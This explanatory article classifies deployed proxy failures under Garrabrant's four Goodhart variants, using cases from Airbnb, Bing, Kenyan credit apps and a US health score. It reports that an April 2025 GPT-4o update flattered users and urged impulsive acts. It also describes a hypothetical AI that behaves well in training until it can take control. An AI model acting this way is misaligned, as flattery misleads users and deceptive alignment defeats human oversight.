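# Which kind of Goodhart failure? Classifying deployed proxy failures as regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial

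## Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people target it. A central bank that targets the money supply to hold down inflation is using a proxy for its goal, and so is a company that trains a language model to score well with human raters. In both cases the proxy can stop tracking the goal, and pushing harder on the proxy then achieves less of the goal, or none of it.

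Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated it half in jest in 1975. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) that it covers at least four different mechanisms, and called them regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave each variant a small formal model and split all but the regressional one into subtypes. The distinctions matter in practice because a remedy for one variant may do nothing about another.

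### The remark of 1975 and the popular wording

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank soon asked him whether the demand for money in Britain, meaning how much money people want to hold, could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. His 1970 estimates pointed to a fairly stable relationship, both for narrow money and for £M3, a broader measure that also counts deposits that earn interest. The Bank took this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let it manage the money supply through interest rates alone, and it lifted the controls in 1971. Over the next two years, broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it.

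Goodhart attributes a large part of the breakdown to the reform, though critics blamed loose monetary policy. The reform freed banks to compete, and they raised interest rates on deposits so much that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. The relationship for narrow money held up. Goodhart also observed that between 1972 and 1974 such relationships became unreliable in most developed countries, and that the worst breakdown almost always affected the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

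He turned that pattern into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference. In the version Manheim and Garrabrant quote, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart's memoir has a stricter version, about governments, in which the regularity does collapse rather than only tending to.

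Most people know a different wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities. Hoskin (1996) had already put it almost the same way in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*.

Goodhart's sentence describes a relation between two quantities that somebody found in past data and then relied on. The popular wording mentions only the measure, doesn't specify what it measured or how well, and drops Goodhart's hedge. Goodhart's version is more useful for classifying failures because a relation between two quantities can break in several ways, and we can ask which one happened.

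### Goal, proxy, selection and intervention

Manheim and Garrabrant start from a system that can be in many states. They call the person or body in charge the regulator, which might be a company, a government agency or a team that trains an AI model. The goal, G, assigns each state a number for its value to the regulator. Regulators rarely know G well enough to act on it, so they act on a proxy, M, which also assigns each state a number and which they can measure. The error, X, is the difference between the two, X = M − G.

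A regulator can use a proxy M in two ways, selection and intervention. Selection means choosing among existing options by their value of M, as when a university admits the applicants with the best exam results. In the simplest version, the regulator sets a threshold and keeps every state whose M lies above it. Raising the threshold increases the optimization pressure, which is how strongly outcomes are pushed towards high values of M. Intervention means acting on the world to change M itself, as when a university coaches its applicants for the exam.

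A Goodhart effect, on Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between the intended goal and its proxy collapse.

Garrabrant's example is height in basketball. A team wants ability (G) and selects players by height (M), which correlates with ability and also directly helps. The failure is regressional if the team simply takes the tallest candidate. The best player when Garrabrant wrote was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. The extremal case is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all. The adversarial case is a young player who lies about his height in the hope of getting into the NBA. Garrabrant's causal example makes height the goal instead.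 Someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people tend to play well, and so takes up basketball. If height is the proxy again, the corresponding mistake would be a coach putting the team in high-heeled shoes.

### Regressional Goodhart

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high proxy value also selects for error. In the model M = G + X, M is the proxy, G is the goal and X is normally distributed noise. The options with the highest M usually have both a high G and a high X, so their goal value falls predictably short of their proxy value.

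A small calculation gives the size of the shortfall. Let G and X be independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their sum M then has variance 2, and the covariance of G with M is 1. For normal variables the expected goal at a given proxy value m is the covariance divided by the variance of M, times m:

E[G | M = m] = (1/2) × m

A proxy value of 4 thus predicts a goal value of 2, and the other 2 is noise. G and X play the same part in the sum, so on average each supplies half of it.

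At M = 4, the goal value averages 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. That average is lower than equally strict selection on the goal itself would achieve. A proxy value of 4 or more occurs about once in 430 draws, and selecting the top 1 in 430 by G instead would give goal values of at least 2.8.

If the regulator pushes harder, to M = 6, the expected goal is 3. The shortfall has grown from 2 to 3, but so has the expected goal, and in this model more selection never lowers it. Garrabrant therefore calls the regressional variant by far the most benign of the four. He also calls it the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever proxy and goal are not exactly the same. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the outcome can be worse with other kinds of noise, since it depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large goal values.

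In the model above, M is unbiased, so options whose true value is 2 have an average proxy value of 2. But an estimate that is unbiased across all options tends to be too high for the option picked because its estimate was highest, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*. Halving every value of M corrects this overestimate but doesn't change which option is picked, because the ranking stays the same.

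That last reassurance depends on how the noise is distributed. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a normally distributed goal with variance 1 and a proxy that equals the goal plus or minus 10, with even odds. An option with a proxy value of 12 almost certainly has a goal value of 2, since the only alternative is 22, which the goal never reaches in practice. Similarly, an option with a proxy value of −7 almost certainly has a goal value of 3. A regulator who knows how the noise works can therefore tell that the option with the far lower score is better.

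### Extremal Goodhart

In the regressional model, the same rule connects M and G everywhere. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches states where the relation observed in ordinary states no longer holds. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they predict outside the range of their data. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways extremal Goodhart arises.

One is model insufficiency, in which the regulator has learned an approximation that works well where the data lie, and selection then moves away from there. The paper writes this as M = G(s) + G′(s), which can be read as the goal in state s plus the approximation's error in that state. Suppose the true relation is G = M − M²/100 and all the observations lie between M = 0 and M = 5. In that range, "G equals M" is never off by more than 0.25, so few analysts would include the squared term. But G peaks at 25 when M = 50 and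 falls back to zero at M = 100. This kind of failure occurs in machine learning when someone fits too simple a curve because the higher-order terms looked negligible in the sample.

The other is a change in regime. The regulator may have learned the right relation for the observed region, but a different one applies beyond it: G = M + x up to some value a, and G = M + y above a. The change may come from the instrument or from the world. A wind gauge can read too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so readings at the top of the scale no longer correspond to the expected amount of damage. In the world, the relation between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer.

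A geometrical example from Garrabrant shows how extremal failure differs from regressional failure. M and G follow a correlated normal distribution, but only points inside a large circle of radius r around the origin can exist. The procedure draws k points and keeps the one with the highest M. As k grows, the chosen point at first improves on both M and G. Once k is large enough, it lies at the far edge of the circle, close to M = r, where G is close to zero. The boundary then determines the result, and the correlation no longer matters. Without the circle, the extremal failure disappears but the regressional one remains.

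Demski and Garrabrant write that someone who optimizes weakly may see no warning of trouble, because the proxy does work in the region that weak optimization reaches.

### Causal Goodhart

Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's intervention raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal, or changes the relation between the two. Garrabrant's original definition covered only the first case, in which the proxy and the goal correlate but the proxy does not cause the goal, so raising the proxy leaves the goal unchanged. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain.

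Manheim and Garrabrant widened this to include cases where the regulator understood a relation correctly but the intervention itself can change it. For example, a developer who uses a model of local wind speeds to place windmills may build so many that they change the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant then sort the cases by the point at which the regulator intervenes.

The regulator may intervene on a shared cause of M and G. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains general test-taking skill in students sitting two tests with correlated scores. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each score is the sum of that skill and an independent component, all with variance 1, with one test as the proxy and the other as the goal. The two scores then have a correlation of one half across students. If the teacher brings every student to the same level of skill, three points above the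 old average, both scores rise by three points on average, so the goal improves. But the correlation between them falls to zero, and a good result on one test no longer helps identify the students who will do well on the other. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the outcome need not be worse than before, but the change undermines any further selection or intervention that relies on M.

The regulator may instead intervene on an intermediary, a variable on the path from goal to proxy. For example, learning may lead pupils to finish their homework, which raises their marks. If a school does the homework for them, it raises their marks without affecting their learning, and the two become independent.

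The regulator may instead set the proxy directly, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. For example, a teacher might change the grades in the register.

Garrabrant's test for distinguishing the causal variant from the others is to find a case in which the proxy is already high, instead of making it high. If the failure goes away, it was causal. For example, players who are tall without high heels do tend to play better, and days when many people carry umbrellas do tend to be wet. Manheim and Garrabrant add that a regulator who gets the causal structure wrong but only selects among existing cases can suffer a worse regressional or extremal failure, but not a causal one. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good example of causal failure from AI, and he supposed that AI systems could easily avoid such errors.

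### Adversarial Goodhart

In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent whose aims differ from the regulator's acts in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who exploit a metric for their own purposes from agents whom the regulator has rewarded for raising it.

Campbell's law belongs with the former. Under this law, the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The cobra effect belongs with the latter. It is named after a story, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

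In the model for Campbell's law, an agent can benefit without altering the regulator's metric. That metric is the regulator's goal plus error, M = G + X. The agent knows this and favours states in which X multiplied by the agent's own goal is high. If X averages zero, this product has no correlation with the agent's goal across all states. The agent still benefits because the regulator then keeps only states with a high M. X tends to be positive in those states, so among them a high product does mean a high value for the agent.

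Adversarial Goodhart is defined by who acts and why, so it can overlap with the other three variants. A bounty hunter who breeds cobras manipulates a metric, which is a causal failure in form, and other agents may make regressional or extremal failures worse. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the case of the teacher who alters grades is causal if the teacher is the regulator, and adversarial if the teacher is an agent whom somebody else is trying to regulate. Classifying a real failure therefore requires first deciding whose goal G is.

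Goodhart's own example has the same problem. Garrabrant says the adversarial mechanism is the main one behind the original law, and the banks of 1972 were pursuing their own profits. But in Goodhart's account, they could do so because the Bank of England had changed the rules, and Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure causal when the regulator's intervention alters the relation.

The second agent can also be an AI system. Garrabrant applies the variant to one that behaves well only until it is strong enough to take control. The goal is a system that always does what people want, the proxy is that it does so during training, and the system has an incentive to satisfy the proxy whatever it plans to do later. Demski and Garrabrant argue more generally that a search through a large enough space of possible programs is bound to find some that carry out adversarial strategies, even if nobody set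 out to build an adversary.

### What each variant requires, and what is not a Goodhart failure

Regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from selection alone. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention by the regulator, and adversarial Goodhart requires another agent. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that, "roughly speaking", the variants begin to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization increases. They give reasons for parts of this order but no measurements.

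A measure can also fail, independently of Goodhart's law, because it was never related to the goal. If a coach drafts players by shirt number, the team will end up average no matter how hard the coach optimizes, because shirt number has no relation to ability. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) makes the same distinction. He grants that some statistical regularities are spurious, but says the law concerns genuine ones that depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. The British demand for money is a good example, since the relationship held while the lending controls were in place.

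Calling something a Goodhart failure therefore requires showing that M carried information about G before anyone optimized it, and that optimizing M made it a worse guide to G. The umbrella example qualifies, since umbrellas and rain go together until someone carries an umbrella for some reason other than expecting rain. Regressional Goodhart fits less well. In the normal model, selection doesn't change the rule that connects M to G. The only mistake is reading a proxy value of 4 as a goal value of 4. This is one reason some writers doubt that this variant belongs under the law.

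An AI benchmark can become misleading as developers optimize for it, or it can be misleading from the start. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes the first kind, the Goodhart failure, in which a score that once tracked a capability stops tracking it as developers train on data that include the test items or report their results selectively. A benchmark with wrong answers in its key would misjudge systems even before anyone tuned a model to it. A single misleading score could come from either kind of failure, so telling them apart requires results from before the tuning began.

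## Deployed failures that fit a single variant

The four labels are useful in practice if each mechanism produces a distinct pattern in the data and needs a different fix. Someone whose measure has failed should then identify the mechanism before trying to fix the measure. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant gives a test for the causal variant and a remedy for each of the four, and his models imply tests for the other three.

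| Question | A yes points to | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the goal still rise with the proxy, only by less? | Regressional | Keep choosing the highest proxy value, but correct the forecast or measure again with an independent proxy |
| Does the goal turn down past some point? | Extremal | Aim for a high proxy value, but stay near the states in which the proxy was learned |
| Does the failure vanish if high-proxy cases are merely sampled and not produced? | Causal | Choose among existing cases, or check that the proxy causes the goal before changing it |
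| Did another agent respond to the measure? | Adversarial | Keep the measure secret |

Garrabrant recommends quantilization and regularization for extremal failures. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 10 per cent of options by proxy value instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Regularization penalizes extreme solutions. He is least confident about the adversarial variant, where he thinks secrecy may work against ordinary people but probably not against a superintelligent system.

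Some cases will get a yes to more than one question. A yes to the last question should settle the label as adversarial whatever the other answers are, because another agent can also produce a regressional, extremal or causal pattern. The sampling question comes next, since only an intervention can cause a causal failure. If someone has measured the goal at several levels of the proxy, the shape of the curve then separates regressional from extremal failures.

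### Regressional: adding up the winners at Airbnb

Web companies use A/B tests to decide on many changes. They show the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another, then launch the new one if it does significantly better. A company can estimate what a year of launches has achieved by adding up the gains from the winning tests. Lee and Shen (2018) studied this problem in *Winner's Curse*, after Shen's team faced it at the home-rental company Airbnb. As *MUSE* (2025) describes their work, a sum that counts only the significant experiments can overstate the total impact.

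Here the goal is the true effect of the launched changes, the proxy is the measured effect, and the error comes from the random assignment of users to groups. Each test gives an unbiased estimate, but when the company launches only the winners, it selects for lucky errors as well as real gains.

The simplest case is easy to calculate. Suppose a company tests 10 versions of a page that are all equally good, and each result is the true value plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that a single result's noise stays below x is Φ(x), the normal distribution function, so the chance that all 10 stay below x is Φ(x)¹⁰. This equals one half at x = 1.50, so half the time the winner looks at least 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. The average is slightly higher:

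E[highest of 10] = ∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

where φ is the normal density. With 2 versions the average is 0.56, and with 100 it is 2.51.

The company loses nothing by its choice in this example, because all 10 versions are equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives more than one definition of the winner's curse, and two of them help separate a bad choice from a bad forecast. One subtracts the true value of the best option from the highest estimate, and the other subtracts the true value of the option the company chose. The second figure exceeds the first by whatever the company lost by choosing the wrong option. In this example, both figures are 1.54.

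Real changes differ in quality, so suppose the true effects of 100 proposed changes vary with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise still has a standard deviation of 1. The company launches every change that measures above 1.96, a common threshold for statistical significance. About 8 changes pass, and their measured gains total 21.6, but their true gains total only 10.8. If the company raises the threshold to 3, the average measured gain per launch rises from 2.6 to 3.5 and the average true gain from 1.3 to 1.75. This pattern is regressional because the goal still rises with the proxy, but at half the rate.

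Demski and Garrabrant think this variant looks like the easiest to beat, and their advice is to "just use Bayes". *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* does so for launched features. It assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that each measurement adds noise with variance τ². The corrected estimate is a weighted average of the measured effect and μ:

corrected effect = (σ² × measured effect + τ² × μ) / (σ² + τ²)

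In the example above, this halves every measured gain and brings the total to the correct 10.8. The corrected total is right on average, even though the company picked the winners, as long as its beliefs about μ and σ² are right. A company that overestimates how much its ideas usually achieve will correct too little.

Lee and Shen proposed an adjustment that aims to remove the bias from the total. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse” arising from selection*, a reader writes that Airbnb's correction doesn't look very effective. The blog recommends multilevel modelling, which estimates all the experiments together and pulls the noisy results towards the group average. Both sides accept that selection causes the bias, but they disagree about how to correct it.

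Garrabrant's other remedy, a second proxy with independent error, doesn't require beliefs about past effects. The company runs the winning version against the old one again, on fresh users, and takes its estimate from the second run. Because the users are new, the luck that helped the version win the first run doesn't affect the second. Each test then takes more time and more users.

The calculation above produces a twofold overstatement even when every team is honest, so the failure can be explained without gaming. Adversarial is still the strongest alternative to regressional here, because product teams want their launches to look successful and might also inflate the total by stopping a test on a good day or reporting the most flattering of several measures. An extremal failure would require true gains to fall as the company raised its bar, and nothing in how these tests work suggests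 that they do.

### Extremal: the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company wanted the model to be more intuitive and helpful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model instead flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

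OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, dated 2 May, it explained that it trains its models with several reward signals at once, each of which scores the model's replies, and that the weights on these signals shape the result. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

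The goal was a reply that served the user, and the proxy was the reward, which now included the user's immediate approval. Approval is informative in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour the more agreeable reply, and a model trained far enough towards approval will agree with users when it should be honest.

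The strongest support for the extremal reading is that each change had looked beneficial on its own. A toy model shows how such changes can do harm when combined. Let a stand for how much more agreeable the model becomes, and suppose the benefit to users is 2a − a², which peaks at a = 1. Three separate changes each raise a by 0.8. One change alone gives a benefit of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Two together give 0.64. All three give −0.96, which is worse than making no change, even though a developer who tested each one separately would see three improvements.

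OpenAI's evidence for a downturn is weaker than the toy model's. The company published no measurements of user benefit at different strengths of the feedback signal, so the evidence is limited to a comparison of two versions and the company's own early assessment of the cause. The separate changes may also have looked good only because OpenAI's tests couldn't detect flattery. Its launch process included no evaluation for sycophancy, and the behaviour tests it did run generally looked good.

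The A/B test could not have supplied the missing warning. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are closely related to the signal it had just trained on. A second proxy helps only if its errors are independent of the first proxy's errors, and a user who rewards flattery in training will probably reward it in a test too. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who were judging the replies by another standard, did report that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the numbers were good.

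Demski and Garrabrant expect extremal failures to be harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. The remedy that worked fits the extremal label. OpenAI went back to the earlier version, whose mix of signals had produced more balanced replies. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results are good. The tests cover something the proxy missed, and the launch rule means a good score alone is not enough to release a model.

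A causal reading fits almost as well. Approval has at least two causes, the quality of a reply and how pleasant it is to hear, and training raised approval through the second. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) labels a similar pattern "causal". In that pattern, a model trained on human judgements learns to favour long answers because they tend to be more informative, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better.

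Garrabrant's sampling test gives a different result on both. Suppose OpenAI had drawn thousands of replies to each question from the unchanged old model and kept the one that users would approve of most. If users favour agreement, this search would probably find flattering replies too, so the failure would occur without any intervention. Giving the feedback signal a small weight also seems to have been useful, which is hard to explain if the signal had acted through the wrong causal path from the start. Extremal is therefore the better label, but by a smaller margin than in the other three cases, and OpenAI could have resolved the question by publishing results at several weights. The adversarial label fits poorly because the users who pressed the button were saying what they liked and had no plan to distort the model.

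### Causal: the Bing bug that raised queries and revenue

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that two of the company's key measures improved, with distinct queries per user rising by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives had made query share (its portion of searches across all search engines) and revenue per search two of their top long-term goals.

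People who don't find an answer search again, which raises the number of queries. They also click on more advertisements, because the advertisements have become more useful relative to the results beside them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until the customers leave.

The goal was a search engine that people find useful and come back to. The number of queries is a sensible proxy for this as long as nobody tampers with the results, since people who like a search engine use it more. The bug raised the number of queries by making the results worse, so the extra queries came from frustrated users. If Bing had merely looked for existing users with many queries, without changing the results, it would presumably have found people who relied on it.

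Kohavi and colleagues found the fault by splitting the measure into its parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a stretch of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. In an experiment, the experimenters set the number of users in each group, so that number doesn't measure quality. Satisfied users come back more often, so sessions per user should rise when the search engine improves. Queries per session should usually fall, because a good search engine answers the question quickly, though a fall can also mean that people have given up.

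The total number of queries can be misleading. For example, a hypothetical user who has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each makes 20 queries. If worse results push this to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises by 10%, to 22. If the user then gets frustrated and has only 8 sessions a month, the total drops to 17.6. An experiment that ends before the user's habits change would record only the increase.

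Bing made sessions per user a key part of the criterion it used to judge experiments. Kohavi and colleagues recommend against using queries alone, and against using revenue per user without other constraints. Their fix differs a little from Garrabrant's advice, which is to check that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on it. Return visits, like queries, are a result of Bing's usefulness and not a cause of it, but a bad results page can't easily produce them.

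Nobody at Microsoft had spoiled the results on purpose to raise queries, so strictly speaking the optimization had not yet happened. The bug showed what would have happened if Bing had launched whatever raised its two measures, and Kohavi and colleagues remark that a team with those criteria would degrade quality on purpose. Amazon did launch such a change. Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up advertisements won A/B tests there because they raised revenue in the very short term. They stayed on the site for months, until he and his colleagues could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness, and revenue with it.

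Extremal is the second-best fit, because very poor results are unusual for a search engine, but an extremal failure needs a range in which a smaller push in the same direction does some good. A little user feedback may have improved GPT-4o, whereas slightly worse search results are still worse and should still lead people to search a little more. Queries per user also stayed within a familiar range. A 10% rise is large for an experiment, but heavy users exceed the average by far more than that every day. The adversarial label doesn't apply because users were responding to the page in front of them, not to Bing's measure, which most had never heard of.

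### Adversarial: phone use and a scoring rule in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps that judge applicants by how they use their phones. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) cite an estimate that about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding around 2018. They add that manipulation has become common as borrowers learn which behaviour raises their credit limits. To measure it, they built their own app and ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Nairobi.

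Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so the app paid people for appearing to be a certain kind of person. In a typical week, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, roughly 10 dollars, if the app predicted from their calls and texts that they were high earners. Other challenges rewarded people for seeming intelligent or active on their phones. The goal was an accurate classification, which the researchers could check against a survey and a test that each person took on the day they enrolled. The proxy was a score computed from up to three kinds of phone use.

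The experiment had three stages. In the first, the researchers recorded how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. In the second, they paid participants to change one behaviour at a time, for example 3 shillings for each text sent, to learn how hard each behaviour was to fake. Texts were very easy to fake. Each additional US cent per text led to about 25 more texts in a week, while an additional cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by half a person.

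In the third stage, the researchers compared a standard scoring rule, fitted to the undisturbed data, with one that accounted for how hard it is to fake behavior. They also varied at random whether participants saw the formula or knew only which type of person the app was meant to identify. This second variation directly tests the fourth diagnostic question, because the rule and the reward stay the same and only people's knowledge of the rule changes.

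| Scoring rule | Typical error, formula hidden | Typical error, formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Allowing for manipulation | $3.80 | $4.31 |

These root-mean-square errors, pooled over the three challenges, are large compared with the average weekly payout of about $3. When participants saw the formula, the standard rule's error rose by 23%. The error of the rule that allowed for manipulation also rose, but it was 13% lower than the standard rule's.

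Björkegren and colleagues model the response with a formula that is short if we take one behaviour at a time and a person of ordinary skill at faking:

change in behaviour = payment per action / cost of faking

The standard rule for income added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text, because high earners in the sample called more and texted less. The estimated cost of faking was 0.591 for calls and 0.035 for texts. The formula therefore predicts one more call and 11 fewer texts. The other rule cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, which lowers the predicted drop to 3 texts, and barely changed the payment for calls.

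Faking does damage because people do it to different degrees. If everyone faked equally, the designer could subtract the same amount from every score and lose nothing. The researchers estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of skill finds it 2.5 times easier to game the rule than someone at the 10th. A score therefore reflects skill at gaming as well as income, and the rule can't separate the two.

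The evidence is stronger for the pooled results than for any single challenge. In the income challenge, people who saw the formula made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts than in ordinary weeks, as the rule rewarded. The standard errors were 9 calls and 15 texts, so neither change is clearly different from zero. People who knew only that the app was looking for high earners tended to do the opposite, making fewer calls and sending more texts, but these estimates are just as noisy.

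The proxies were also weak before anyone gamed them. A rule with three behaviours explained about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% of the variation in intelligence, compared with 62% of the variation in overall phone activity. For intelligence, there was hardly any relation for manipulation to destroy. The August 2026 update to the appendix of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) supports this with errors predicted by the model. Disclosure would raise the standard income rule's error from $3.57 to $3.88, while the manipulation-robust rule would keep the error at $3.59. For intelligence, the predicted error stays between $4.97 and $4.99 with either rule, whether or not people see it.

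Garrabrant's remedy of secrecy worked, since errors were lower while the formula stayed hidden. But a lender can't count on keeping a formula secret when thousands of borrowers can share what they learn, and some regulators require disclosure. Many companies therefore keep the rule hidden and refit it as people adapt. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach on an example they chose to show how it can fail. The standard rule's squared error was 0.27 when nobody gamed it and 3,961 when people did. With gaming, the error fell to 626 after one refit, 8.4 after two and 2.1 after a hundred. Their own rule had an error of 1.9 without any refitting. Its error was 9.2 when nobody gamed it, so it is a poor choice where people have no reason to game the score.

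To allow for manipulation, a lender must know what manipulation costs, and few lenders will run an experiment for months to find out. A survey is a cheaper way to estimate those costs. In the 2026 appendix, an income rule built on survey estimates captures most of the improvement, with a predicted error of $3.64 when the rule is disclosed.

The Kenyan case is also causal in form, like breeding cobras for the bounty, since sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer. Adversarial is the better label because the error grew when participants learned the formula. In the Bing case, by contrast, worse search results would drive up queries whether or not users knew how Bing measured success. The extremal label fits the Kenyan case poorly, because making a dozen more or fewer calls or texts in a week doesn't take anyone outside the range of behavior already observed.

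### Applying the remedies to the wrong cases

If the labels matter, a remedy for one variant should do little for another. The Bing case supports this most clearly. Halving the measured gains, as the correction for regressional failure did in the launch example, would still leave queries up by 5% and revenue by 15%, so the bug would still look like an improvement. Repeating the experiment on fresh users would only confirm the result, because the effect on queries was real. Moderation, the remedy for extremal failure, would give users slightly bad results instead of very bad ones. Secrecy would not help at Bing or at Airbnb, where the total comes out too high even if nobody knows the launch rule.

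Regularization can backfire when people game a score. Björkegren and colleagues give an example with two behaviours, one of which predicts the outcome better but is much easier to fake. LASSO, a common form of regularization, shrinks the weights in a formula and drops the behaviours that help least with prediction. It measures this on data from before people game the score, so it drops the behaviour that is hard to fake and keeps the one that people will manipulate as soon as the rule takes effect.

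Some remedies help with more than one variant. Even with the formula hidden, the manipulation-robust rule did slightly better than the standard one in Kenya. The researchers suggest that its smaller weights may be the reason, since smaller weights guard against noise as well as gaming. The causal and adversarial repairs are also similar. Bing moved to a measure that poor results can't easily raise, and the Kenyan rule put less weight on behaviour that people can easily fake. Microsoft's analysts could find out how poor results raised the old measure by working out why people search twice. The researchers in Nairobi had to pay people to look for ways to game the rule, and they note that people may find easier ways if they have longer.

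## Deployed failures that fit several variants at once

A single mechanism explains most of what went wrong in each of the Airbnb, Bing and Nairobi cases. Other failures involve several. A company's own action and other people's reactions to it can damage the same measure, and an interested party can exploit ordinary noise. For these failures, it helps to ask which fact, if checked, would rule a label out. Which labels fit also depends on whose goal counts as G, and for some choices of G there was hardly any failure.

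### A health-care score that predicted cost

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so many systems use commercial software that scores patients' risk to decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, which Healthcare Finance News identifies as an Optum product. At the hospital they studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th.

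The software uses a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's medical costs in the next year. In the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients, the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Both findings hold because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. To explain the lower costs, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport and time off work, and to problems of trust and bias between Black patients and the health system.

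They then simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This failure could be called regressional because cost depends on access to care as well as on need. Manheim and Garrabrant call a factor like access an ignored additional cause. If it is distributed like the noise the regulator already expected, it only makes the regressional error larger. Something like this surely happens within each group, since unusually expensive treatment gives some patients high scores.

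Between the groups, though, access doesn't behave like noise. Take the model M = G + X again, with need and noise both normal with variance 1. Suppose two groups have the same needs, but poor access lowers every cost in the second group by 0.5. At a given score m, the expected need is then:

first group: m / 2

second group: (m + 0.5) / 2

The second group is sicker by 0.25 at every score, so selection doesn't create or widen the gap, but it does change how many people the gap excludes. A threshold of 0 admits 50% of the first group and 36% of the second. A threshold that admits 3% of the first group admits only 1.3% of the second.

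A Goodhart failure requires optimization to have made the proxy a worse guide to the goal, but Black patients almost certainly cost less than equally ill white patients before anyone ranked patients by cost. The $1,801 gap is an average over the whole sample, and the programme enrolled only 1.3% of that sample. Obermeyer and colleagues also note that researchers have known of lower spending on Black patients for at least two decades. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* classifies the case as "label bias", where the label is the quantity a model learns to predict, and treats it as a mistake in defining the model. Label bias describes the racial gap better than any of the four Goodhart variants.

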